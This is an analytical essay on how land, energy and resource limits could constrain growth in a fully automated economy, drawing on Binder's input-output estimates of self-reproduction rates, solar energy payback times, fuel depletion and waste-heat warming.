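An existing lorry burns a certain amount of diesel per kilometre whatever diesel costs, so its owner can save fuel only by driving less. Before the lorry is built, its designer can choose a lighter body or a different engine. Economists call this putty-clay technology, because the design can be changed only until the machine is built. Casey (2019) models American energy use this way, and the model reproduces both the low short-run elasticity and the higher long-run one.

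The speed of adjustment then depends on how quickly old equipment wears out. Çakır Melek and Orak use average depreciation rates of 14.8% a year for equipment and 2.8% for structures. At those rates, half of today's equipment would be gone in a little over four years, and half of today's structures in about 24.

Inventing better designs adds a further delay. When research shifts towards whichever input has become expensive, economists call it directed technical change. A 1% improvement in energy efficiency saves 1% of the energy bill, so the reward for inventing it quadruples when energy rises from 2% of costs to 8%.

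In *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), Hassler and colleagues find that energy-saving technology in the United States hardly improved from 1949 to 1973, and energy use per worker rose along with output per worker. Then oil prices jumped, energy-saving technology improved quickly, and energy use per worker began to fall. They model this with a fixed number of researchers who can work either on saving energy or on making capital and labour more productive. If energy becomes scarce, its share of income rises, researchers switch to saving it, and the share comes back down. The share settles where an additional researcher would be equally useful in either kind of work.

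With the model's parameters, a given research effort improves energy efficiency roughly twelve times as fast as it improves the productivity of capital and labour, and by a rough calculation this puts the long-run energy share near 7%. So an economy with an elasticity of substitution of 0.02 from one year to the next behaves over decades as if the elasticity were about one. In a simulation of the world economy, oil use rises for 46 years and then declines, while output keeps growing because efficiency improves faster than oil use falls. The model sets no physical minimum on the energy a task needs, so it cannot show how long this could continue.

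Känzig and Williamson find a smaller role for prices. They estimate that energy price shocks account for about a third of the variation in energy-saving technology after eight years. Most of the rest comes from breakthroughs that prices do not explain, some of which they suggest were prompted by government schemes such as Energy Star. They also find that expensive energy slows progress in saving capital and labour. An automated economy that had to redirect its research towards land or energy might therefore improve more slowly elsewhere.

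### Why a small share of costs can mislead

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, in a competitive economy, a small percentage change in one industry's productivity changes total output by that percentage times the industry's sales as a fraction of GDP. If oil sales are 2% of GDP and producers get 1% less oil from the same effort, output falls by 0.02%. Because this result covers only small changes, it doesn't show that a large shortage of natural resources would do little harm, even if they take only 3% of world income.

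Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that Walmart and the American electricity industry each have sales of about 4% of GDP. Hulten's theorem therefore gives shocks to the two equal weight, but it holds only for small changes. Losing most of the country's electricity would clearly be worse than losing most of its Walmarts. When customers cannot do without a product, a large shortage raises its price so much that its share of spending rises, and each further loss hurts more than the last.

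They correct for this by averaging the share before the shock with the share after it. Crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, after producers restricted supply and the Iranian revolution disrupted it further. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil output fell 13% relative to its trend. Using the 1972 share gives a loss of 0.23% of world output, while using the average share of 4.7% gives 0.61%, nearly three times as much. The true loss was probably larger, since the calculation leaves out the effects on investment and employment. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, adds that a further cut of the same size would have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972.

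Multiplying every other input by ten makes land as scarce relative to them as removing nine-tenths of it would. In the worked example, using land's initial 10% share would give an estimate that output rises 7.9-fold. With σ = 0.5, output rises only 5.3-fold. Averaging land's initial and final shares gives a much closer estimate of 4.9-fold.

Bottlenecks of this kind can last for decades. Baqaee and Farhi also calculate that American productivity would have grown by about 87% between 1948 and 2014 if each industry had kept its 1948 weight, compared with the actual 68%. Industries with slow productivity growth took a rising share of spending and held the total back, and 66 years of innovation did not remove the effect. This is a reason to doubt that substitution always becomes easy in the long run.

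### Malthus, Jevons and the question of speed

People who expect other inputs to replace land and resources can point to the poor record of forecasts that assumed otherwise. In his 1798 essay on population, Malthus argued that the number of people would always press against the food supply. This fairly described most of history up to then, but it stopped holding. *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* attributes the error to his assumption that food supply depended mainly on the area under cultivation. Yields rose, and better transport, storage and processing got more of the harvest to people who needed it.

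Coal also replaced land in uses such as growing firewood and feeding draught animals. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses a study by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) of centuries of British data. Population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750. If the economy had kept its old structure, this growth should have made land rents soar, but they stayed almost flat, so the economy must have come to depend less on land.

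In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons calculated that if British coal consumption kept growing at 3.5% a year, it would reach about 2,600 million tons in 1961, which no mines could supply at a bearable cost. He dismissed petroleum as a replacement because he thought its supply was more limited and uncertain than that of coal. British coal output peaked in 1913 at under 300 million tons, so Jevons was right that the growth could not last. But he was wrong to think that British prosperity depended on it, since incomes kept rising with the help of oil, gas and far more efficient engines.

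Prices also support the optimists. Hassler and colleagues show that, after inflation, the prices of lead, zinc and copper have had no lasting upward trend over one to three centuries, though fossil fuel prices rose 1% to 2% a year after the Second World War. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* treats stable resource prices alongside rising productivity as evidence that people can change how they combine inputs when one runs short. Some optimists conclude that it is up to sceptics to explain why raw materials would stop growth now when they never have before. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) goes further and argues that once machines have replaced labour, no combination of resource constraints and construction delays could bring growth back down to ordinary rates.

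Ecologists have objected that some inputs have no substitute. *The Macroecology of Sustainability* gives the example of phosphate, which every living thing needs and which farmers spread as fertiliser. It adds that one shortage can worsen another. Farmers have grown more food on the same area by using more oil, water and phosphate, so some of what replaced land was other natural resources. This is a good objection to the claim that substitution always works, but it doesn't show that any particular resource will run short soon.

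Speed is the more serious problem for the optimists. Britain took generations to escape its dependence on land, and the American response to the oil shocks took decades. Output growing at 30% a year rises tenfold in under nine years, and output that doubles every year does so in a little over three. If substitution went at its historical pace, elasticities would stay near their short-run values for much of an explosive boom, and for energy those values are close to zero. Because people can build more power plants, a low elasticity for energy would mainly limit how fast output could grow, whereas a low elasticity for land would limit how high it could go.

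Two things could speed up substitution. First, a fast-growing economy renews its equipment quickly. If the stock of machines doubles every year, only an eighth of it is more than three years old, so equipment with outdated resource needs would soon be a small minority. Second, AI systems would do the research, with far more effort than human engineers put into saving oil after 1973. The historical pace is too pessimistic a guide, but it's hard to say by how much. New designs still need trials, and engineers learn what the next design should save by running the last one. If each generation of designs took a year, an economy growing 30% a year would have time for about nine generations during a tenfold expansion, and one doubling every year would have time for about three.

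## How fast an automated economy could reproduce itself

The growth rates in these examples, 30% a year and a doubling every year, were assumptions. To judge how much scarce land or energy would slow an automated economy, we need an estimate of how fast it could grow if neither ran short. Once machines supply the labour, that speed depends on how much work it takes to make more machines.

The maximum self-reproduction rate is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces in additional productive capital. Economists also call it the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it.

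### A toy economy of steel and machines

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. A machine can make 16 tonnes of steel a year, or it can make other machines. Each new machine takes 8 tonnes of steel and nine months of one machine's time. A tenth of all machines wear out each year, and nobody consumes anything.

The eight tonnes of steel in a new machine take half a year of machine time, and assembly takes another nine months. Each new machine therefore takes 1.25 machine-years of work, so 100 machines can make 80 new ones a year. Ten of these replace worn-out machines, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.7 a year. New machines start work as soon as they are finished, so growth compounds continuously and the stock doubles in (ln 2)/0.7 years, or about one year. The 30% annual threshold for explosive growth is equivalent to a continuous rate of 0.26.

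In symbols, let S be yearly steel output, N yearly machine output and g the growth rate:

S = 8N

N = (g + 0.1)(S/16 + 0.75N)

In the first equation, all the steel goes into machines. The last bracket in the second is the number of machines in use. New machines must replace the tenth that wears out and increase the total by a fraction g. Substituting for S gives 1 = 1.25(g + 0.1), so g = 0.7.

The economy reaches this rate only if 60 of its 100 machines make machines and 40 make steel. With 10 making machines and 90 making steel, it would build about 13 machines a year and lose 10 to wear, so it would grow by about 3%. Most of the steel would go to other uses. Today's economy is closer to the second case, since most of its capital produces things that people consume.

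### The calculation for the United States

Binder did the same sum for the American economy in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts. With 398 industries, the two equations become

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

- x is the list of every industry's yearly output.
- A records what each industry uses up per dollar of output, like the steel in the machines.
- B records the equipment and buildings it needs per dollar of yearly output.
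- D records what it must replace because of wear.

A theorem in matrix algebra guarantees a single highest growth rate and a single mix of industries that can sustain it.

The numbers for A come from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which show what every industry buys from every other. Binder replaces the workers with two new industries, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. Each $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time employees. A server with eight advanced chips costs $425,000, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling. It does the cognitive work of about 130 workers, based on researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. Every industry has to buy enough robots and computing to replace its staff.

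The growth rate also depends on how much of the time factories run. "Emergency" operation means staffing every plant day and night, as in a war, with pauses for maintenance. The last column assumes plants never stop, which is a theoretical maximum. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year, emergency operation | Growth rate per year, plants never stop |
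|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Adding the cost of robots and data centres | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Adding twice as much capital in mining, oil and gas | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Adding construction delays | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Adding consumption | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The fourth row is Binder's estimate of the maximum self-reproduction rate, with doubling times of about 1.2 years and 9 months. The delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings slow growth a lot because capital tied up in an unfinished factory is not yet producing more capital. The doubled mining capital accounts for poorer ores and for replacing fossil fuels.

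After allowing for consumption, the doubling times are about 2.2 and 1.2 years. The adjustment follows the rule in Korinek and Suh's model, where growth equals the maximum rate minus people's impatience, divided by η. Binder's results fit an impatience of about 0.1 and an η of about 1.5. Korinek and Suh's values, 0.04 and 2, would give a growth rate of 0.275 under emergency operation, or about 32% a year, which is only just explosive. At the hours American plants actually work, Binder's growth rate after consumption is 0.23, or 26% a year.

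So, at least with today's methods, resource limits would not have to slow this economy much to take it below the threshold. In Binder's sensitivity tests, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.46, although he writes in his article that such a rise would not affect growth significantly. Multiplying the capital needs of mines and wells by five instead of two cuts the rate to 0.50, almost entirely because of oil and gas.

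Replacing fossil fuels entirely also costs more than the doubled mining capital implies. A grid of solar panels and batteries at projected 2030 costs lowers the rate to 0.45, and nuclear power lowers it to 0.50. Under the consumption rule, these rates give growth of about 26% and 31% a year, before accounting for construction delays. Better methods could raise these figures, but with 2017 methods and no fossil fuels, growth would be near the threshold for explosive growth.

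Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data and got broadly similar rates, so the result does not seem peculiar to the United States. He could not find reliable data for China, but he expects a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

### How long the economy would take to change its composition

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. To reach that mix, construction would have to rise from 4.7% to 19.5% of American output, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. If the toy economy started with 10 machines making machines and 90 making steel, correcting the mix would take nearly two years, even if every new machine went into machine-making and consumers gave up their steel as it was needed.

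The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change for 71 industries, holding consumption at today's level so that nobody becomes poorer. In the model, machinery and metals double within months because they produce so little today. Electricity and other utilities take longest because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. Everything needs energy, so Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

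Under plausible assumptions about saving and delays, an automated economy's output first doubles after roughly four to five years, and the next doubling takes about half as long. If half of output is saved and the delay is six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3, which means average growth of about 17% a year and then 35%. By this measure, growth would become explosive only about four years after full automation.

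Saving more than about 70% of output does not speed up growth, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster. Scrapping old buildings and equipment for parts would gain a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and houses are not much use for building factories.

Binder optimistically assumes that investors start redirecting capital on the first day. But the economy would probably have shifted somewhat towards robots and machinery before automation was complete, so the starting point might be better than the one he uses.

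### Older and cheaper production methods

All of this assumes the production methods of 2017, which firms chose when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder examines what happens if firms choose their methods again when robots and computing can do a worker's job for about 8% of the wage.

Removing things that exist only for human workers, such as office blocks, payroll departments and truck cabs, raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88, assuming the shortest construction delays he considers achievable. Firms would also build less durable equipment. A machine designed to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, since the economy would be about a billion times larger by the time the machine wore out. Adding better management and more labour-intensive methods brings the rate to about 1.3.

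Older production methods could also raise the maximum self-reproduction rate. American input-output tables go back to 1947, and the rate has more than halved since then because firms kept replacing workers with machinery. A mill with fifty workers and little equipment is unprofitable when labour is expensive, but it makes sense when equipment limits growth. Binder identified 97 industries whose products are comparable across the decades and used an optimisation program to pick the best methods from five years between 1947 and 2017. Combined with most of the other changes, this gives a maximum rate of 1.69 to 1.84 a year. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

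The upper half of that range is much less secure than the lower half. The limits on how cheaply firms could build equipment are engineering guesses by the AI model Claude, not measurements. The delay estimates include no time for permits. Binder also did not recalculate the effect of resource depletion for the new mix of methods. He is most confident about removing what only humans need. Adding the old methods only for goods that can be compared in physical units, such as tonnes, gives 1.12, which is probably the figure to remember.

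Delays also matter more as capital becomes more productive. If capital produces r times its own value each year, and new capital takes τ years to come into use, the growth rate g satisfies g = re^(−gτ). With a delay of half a year and r = 1, g is 0.70 per year. Doubling r to 2 raises g only to 1.13, and doubling r again to 4 raises g to 1.71.

### Other estimates

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), also arrived at a very short doubling time, 18 months, but by a quite different route. In his model, income shares are 25% for labour, 2% for computers and 50% for all other capital. The remaining 23% acts much like the share of a fixed factor. Computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 35% a year, and other technology improves by 1% a year. When machines take over all the work, the computers' share rises to 27%, and growth is

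(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / 0.23 ≈ 0.45 a year

If computer prices stopped falling, the same formula would give growth of about 4%. So nearly all of Hanson's growth comes from falling computer prices, whereas Binder's requires no technical progress beyond automation. Their answers are similar partly by coincidence, so they do not confirm each other. Hanson also leaves out wear and construction delays. If jobs that only humans can do kept 5% of income, his doubling time would lengthen to 27 months.

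*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also assumes full automation. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists it among the estimates that agree with a doubling time of about a year.

Epoch AI's growth model, GATE, describes how automation arrives, which Binder takes as given. According to *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, investment in chips and research increases effective computing, more computing automates more tasks, and automation feeds into a fairly standard growth model in which a single representative household decides how much to save. But standard growth models count both bulldozers and bridges as capital, and Binder objects that this hides what limits an economy that has to build its own machines.

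Epoch AI's work on robot supply chains is a more direct check. According to the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Epoch found that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged, and that output of established kinds of robot has doubled every 10 to 16 months. Binder's robot stock eventually doubles about once a year. Epoch's evidence is better support than Hanson's figure because it starts from actual parts and factories, although those industries grew inside an economy that could supply everything else they needed.

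### What the input-output tables could miss

The model's fixed recipes bias its estimate in both directions. They lower it because the model cannot replace copper with aluminium when copper becomes expensive. They raise it because the model assumes that the thousandth new steel mill will be as productive as the average existing one, with equally good sites and suppliers.

A more serious weakness is that the tables group millions of products into a few hundred industries and mostly measure them by dollar value, so they can hide a cheap part that only two or three firms know how to make. This hardly matters in steady growth, when those firms expand along with everyone else, but it matters a great deal during the transition to steady growth. An industry that has to become 1,000 times larger needs ten doublings, which takes five years even if it can double every six months, and spare capacity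 in other industries doesn't help.

### Chip plants

Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for such a bottleneck. A plant that makes them costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. It also needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which are made only by the Dutch company ASML and take 12 to 18 months to arrive. A reader commenting on Binder's first post argued that doubling advanced chip production every year might be the main obstacle, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first.

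Binder (commenting as djbinder) replied that chips are a small part of the capital in a fast-growing economy, and that such an economy can make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. He admitted that he had not looked at chips in detail and that his data could include them within a larger industry. He also said that computing costs a thousand times higher than he assumed could slow growth considerably, though he did not expect such costs to last.

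The cost of automating work depends heavily on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. At Binder's central figure, replacing 160 million people, roughly the American workforce, would take about 1.2 million servers, costing a manageable $520 billion or so. If replacing each worker took 100 times as much computing, which is still within Carlsmith's range, the cost would be $52 trillion, nearly half of what the world produces in a year.

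*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant, is much more pessimistic. The engineer estimates that AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise growth in advanced chip capacity only from 14% a year to about 17% or 18% over the next two to three years. A single batch of wafers can take months to pass through a plant, and a new process typically needs a year or two of trial production before enough of the chips work. AI could analyse the defects faster, but it would still have to wait for the wafers. The engineer expects humanoid robots to add little, because the plants already run automatically except for maintenance and repair.

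At 18% a year, capacity doubles in a little over four years. If output needed chips in fixed proportion, that rate would rule out explosive growth. However, the engineer calls the estimate a guess, and it covers AI joining today's supply chain, not an economy in which machines also build ASML's equipment and its suppliers' factories. Better chip designs and software can also get more work out of each wafer. The engineer may well be right about the first few years and Binder about the long run. The second part of Binder's series does not resolve this, because its model has only 71 industries and cannot track advanced chips separately.

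### Who would buy the output

On one view, growth could go no faster than people's wants or incomes. Firms make things because somebody eventually wants to consume them, and nobody wants a new car every other day. Households without wages also could not pay for the cars.

Consumer demand is less of a limit on growth than it appears, at least for the first several doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Faster growth would also not require people to consume less for long, because an economy that reinvested half its output would double both its output and its supply of consumer goods every 20 months. Whether households could afford those goods would depend on who owned the machines or how governments shared the proceeds, but owners and governments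 could also buy the output themselves.

After that, the demand would have to come from somewhere else. Binder's main answer is competition. If two countries start equal, with a maximum growth rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years. Neither could safely stop, particularly if factories can make weapons. Competition could plausibly keep growth going, but only while the countries remain rivals, and rivals sometimes reach agreements.

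### The assumption of full automation

Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. Some common objections do not apply to his calculation. Hammond's critique for the Foundation for American Innovation relies on research becoming less productive, but Binder's calculation includes no research. Even if people prefer human babysitters and singers, factories could still build more factories.

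Tasks inside the factories that machines cannot do are a bigger problem. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everybody freed from the other tasks could do that one. But this requires nearly the whole workforce to do the remaining task, including people who now teach, nurse or cook. If only a fifth of workers did it, output could grow just fourfold, or two doublings. Binder expects AI to have learned the last tasks by the time workers ran short. That may be right, but the argument then rests on a forecast about AI rather than on the tables.

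He gives a similar answer on regulation. If a state or country banned automated factories, they would be built next door, so he expects a ban to fail unless every country joined it. This is a good reason to doubt that one government could stop the process, but it doesn't show that the process would run near its maximum speed, because countries that allowed robots could still take years to approve each power station.

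Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, argues that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That seems correct, and Binder's historical figures illustrate it. By his calculation, the American economy of 1947 could have doubled in well under a year with free labour, but it did not, because labour was not free. Using a maximum rate as a forecast requires evidence that machines will do the work, that their owners will reinvest the proceeds, and that governments will let them build.

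## Energy: how fast supply can grow and how far

If machines can copy themselves in about a year, their energy supply has to grow just as fast. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity was among the slowest industries to expand, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries nearly halved the maximum self-reproduction rate. Energy could therefore slow growth well before the amount of available sunlight became a limit.

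### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power system is the time it takes to produce the energy that went into building it. Suppose a solar panel takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to make and install, and yields 500 kWh a year. Its payback time is two years. If 100 of these panels powered nothing except the making of more panels, they would add 50 a year, and the stock would double in about 1.4 years. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow any faster, even if labour, land and materials cost nothing. With T for the payback time and g for the growth rate,

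g ≤ 1/T

In practice g is lower, because homes and factories use electricity too. If they took half of it, the highest possible g would halve.

The cap applies only once the panels have to power their own expansion. According to Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, solar panels now supply about 240 gigawatts on average, while total world energy use is around 18,000 gigawatts. With an energy payback time of one year, a tenth of the world's energy use would be enough to build 1,800 gigawatts of average solar output in a year, over seven times what exists. Fossil fuels could therefore power a very rapid early expansion of solar, as long as the panel factories could keep up.

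### Solar panels and fossil fuels today

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applies the same idea to every industry. He calculates how long an industry's equipment and buildings must run to produce enough output to replace themselves, counting what all their suppliers use. He assumes that robots and computing do all the work, plants run day and night, and firms no longer buy things that only human workers need. He then compares an economy with today's energy mix to one that runs on electricity from large solar farms instead of fossil fuels.

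| | Today's energy mix | All-electric, solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time, electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Payback time, oil and gas extraction | 40 days | 4 days |
| Payback time, machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Payback time, iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy, per year | 1.15 | 0.48 |

The gap in the first row is so large because fossil fuels already store energy in concentrated form. A gas-fired power station can burn a lot of fuel in a compact plant, whereas a solar farm needs equipment spread over a wide area to collect its energy.

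At 0.48 a year, the economy could double about every 17 months if it reinvested everything. Under the consumption rule Binder used earlier, it would grow about 29% a year, a little short of explosive, and construction delays would lower that further. Binder also agreed with a reader who objected that four hours of batteries are not nearly enough for a reliable solar grid.

Even if energy were free, the maximum growth rate with today's mix would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because making steel and machinery would still take time.

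### How long fossil fuels could carry the growth

Binder's resource estimates, from the first part of the series, suggest that oil could support roughly one doubling of the capital stock, even though the table makes fossil fuels look like the best choice for rapid growth. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. About a third of the oil used to date, some 500 billion barrels, went into building today's capital stock. Doubling that stock would take another 500 billion, plus whatever vehicles and industry burned in the meantime, for a total of 700 to 1,000 billion. A capital stock five times today's would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, more than the recoverable oil that remains.

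Nachtrieb and Smith use a figure of 6,160 billion barrels, four times as much, presumably because they count heavy and shale oils that would be very expensive to produce. Even that would probably not be enough for an economy ten times as large.

Gas would support more growth than oil. People have used only about 16% of recoverable gas, and Binder expects it to run short when the capital stock reaches eight to ten times its present size, after about three doublings. Coal is more plentiful than gas, but miners would have to dig deeper and, in an economy ten times as large, would need about four times as much capital per tonne. Chemical plants can also turn gas or coal into liquid fuel, and Binder says his oil limit applies only to today's production methods.

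Climate damage is a tighter limit on fossil fuel growth than the amount of fuel in the ground. Nachtrieb and Smith put remaining coal at 578,000 exajoules (EJ), over 900 years of current world energy use. At normal emission factors, burning all of it would release around 55,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly twenty times total human emissions since 1850. Governments might tolerate a short burst of fossil fuel growth to get solar factories started, but a few doublings of energy supply using coal would do enormous damage.

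### A solar system designed to copy itself

Binder then estimates how short the energy payback time could be if engineers designed a solar power system purely to reproduce quickly. Silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, and most of their mass is there to help them survive decades outdoors. If the energy supply doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough.

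His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Machines unroll it on the ground and pin it down with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Perovskites are a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures the near-infrared light that passes through.

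Making a square metre of this film takes about 4.1 megajoules (MJ). A sunny site receives 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The film converts 25% of that, and dirt, heat and wiring losses take a fifth of the result, which leaves 40 watts, or about 3.5 MJ a day. The film generates as much energy as it took to make in a little over a day.

Storing electricity for the night and carrying it to users lengthen the payback time. Binder adds iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into iron as they charge and let it rust as they discharge. With these batteries and a 1,000 km power line, the payback time is 10.4 days, nearly two-thirds of which comes from cables, converters and the line. A 3,000 km line would raise the total to 28 days, so the system reproduces fastest if industry moves close to the panels.

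### Adding the factories

The factories that make the panels and cables also cost energy to build, and a fast-growing economy has little time to spread that cost. When the economy grows at rate g, the average piece of equipment is only 1/g old. Binder multiplies each step's contribution to the payback time by the time its plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. Aluminium smelting, for example, contributes about 3 days, and a smelting cell takes 16 days to break even, giving a product of about 46. The 36 processes add up to 154, and the growth rate per day then satisfies

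g(10.4 + 154g) = 1

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to about 16 days. Even with twelve-day transport delays at every link in the supply chain, it would be around a month or less.

Binder again relied on Claude to design the lightest workable factories and estimate their construction times, so these numbers are less certain than they look. A cross-check with the capital that American industries actually use gives a doubling time of 32 days, before delays, which is probably the better figure.

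Several parts of the system do not exist at scale, mainly the perovskite cells. *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment* (Sekkat, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that perovskite panels are only beginning to reach the market. The best laboratory cells with two perovskite layers convert 30.1% of sunlight, and cells that combine perovskite with silicon reach 34.85%, so Binder's 25% for a finished panel is reasonable. But Sekkat and colleagues describe the lifetime of perovskites as uncertain, while silicon panels last 25 to 30 years. The batteries need an iron-based catalyst that Binder requires to last a year, but it has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

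Even if the real payback time were about 104 days, ten times Binder's figure, energy would still allow growth of up to 3.5 a year before counting the factories. That is more than double the 1.5 a year that the rest of the economy could reach with existing methods if energy were free. So better solar technology could probably stop energy from being the slowest part of an automated economy. Until somebody develops it, the relevant figure is the 0.48 for today's panels, or something higher while fossil fuels last. Binder thinks complicated goods such as robots and chips might hold growth back more than energy would.

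### How far sunlight goes

Covering all the world's land with Binder's film would yield about 6,000 terawatts (TW). That is 333 times the 18 TW the world uses now, or 8.4 doublings. The estimate is somewhat high because Binder assumes that all land, including Antarctica, gets as much sunshine as a good site.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times present energy use, nine times Binder's figure. Area and efficiency explain the difference. Land is only 29% of the Earth's surface, so covering the oceans as well would raise Binder's total to about 20,000 TW, or 1,100 times present use, which is close to Epoch AI's thousandfold estimate. To reach 3,000 times, the panels would also have to deliver more than half of the sunlight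 that falls on them, whereas Binder's deliver a fifth. Two-layer cells have a theoretical limit of about 46%, so Forethought's figure looks like an outer bound.

| Panels | Average power | Multiple of today's use | Doublings | Years at one doubling a year | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of all land | 600 TW | 33 | 5.1 | 5 | 13 |
| All land | 6,000 TW | 333 | 8.4 | 8 to 9 | 22 |
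| All land and oceans | 20,000 TW | 1,100 | 10.1 | 10 | 27 |
| Forethought's estimate | 54,000 TW | 3,000 | 11.6 | 12 | 31 |

The disagreement matters little for timing, since Forethought's extra factor of nine adds only about eight years at 30% annual growth. People might not give up a tenth of the land, let alone all of it, however much sunlight it receives.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect energy to be the final limit on the number of robots. They doubt that materials would run out first, because the human body shows that a capable machine can be made mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. They think energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but they take this range from Forethought's note, so it is not independent support.

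### Finite fuels under steady growth

*Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) shows that even at 2.3% annual growth, energy use rises tenfold every century and so reaches physical limits within centuries.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how long a fixed stock of fuel lasts when its use grows steadily. If the world uses D units a year now, and use grows at a continuous rate r, the total it has used after t years is (D/r)(e^(rt) − 1). Setting this equal to the stock R gives

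t = (1/r) ln(1 + rR/D)

The stock R appears inside a logarithm, so even a huge increase in it adds little time, while the growth rate outside the logarithm has a large effect. Their biggest stock is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater that could fuel nuclear fusion. They estimate that the oceans hold 15.8 trillion EJ of it, compared with world energy use of 633 EJ a year. The table applies their formula and resource figures to several growth rates.

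| Yearly growth in energy use | Coal, oil, gas and uranium last | Ocean deuterium lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 years | 25 billion years |
| 3% | 116 years | 690 years |
| 15% | 36 years | 157 years |
| 30% | 21 years | 86 years |
| 100% | 9 years | 34 years |

Ten times as much deuterium would add less than nine years at 30% annual growth. So the large uncertainty about the size of the resource hardly matters if growth continues at these rates.

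The assumption that this growth would continue is weak. Nachtrieb and Smith take their 15% from the recent growth of electricity use in data centres and apply it to all energy. They also treat all data centres as running AI, whereas Forethought estimates that AI accounts for only 10% to 20% of data-centre electricity. In their own simulation, where AI's energy use grows by 15% a year and all other energy use by 2%, solar panels cover the Earth's surface around 2100 and the deuterium lasts until about 2200. They expect rising energy prices to slow AI down. Applying one growth rate to all energy makes more sense under full automation, when steelworks and mines would grow along with the data centres.

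### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Today this is trivial. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at 0.04 watts per square metre averaged over the Earth, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added. But it grows with energy use, however clean the source. In their model, a warmer Earth radiates more heat until it balances the extra input, and the warming is

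ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

- ΔT is the rise in average surface temperature, in degrees Celsius.
- Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre.
- 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, in the same units.
- 288 is the present average temperature in kelvins.

If energy use grew 30% a year, it would reach about 70 times today's level in 16 years, and its waste heat would then match the present effect of greenhouse gases. After about 24 years, at roughly 500 times today's level, the warming would reach 6°C, which Balbi and Lingam treat as a plausible threshold for a global collapse of biodiversity.

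Nachtrieb and Smith set their limit at the boiling point of water, which Earth would reach when energy use is about 22,000 times its present level, after 38 years of 30% annual growth. This is an odd choice of limit, since the planet would become uninhabitable long before then. Dangerous warming would probably also come sooner than Balbi and Lingam's formula implies. The formula gives 0.36°C of waste-heat warming for industrial regions in 2100, while detailed climate simulations give 0.44 to 0.54°C.

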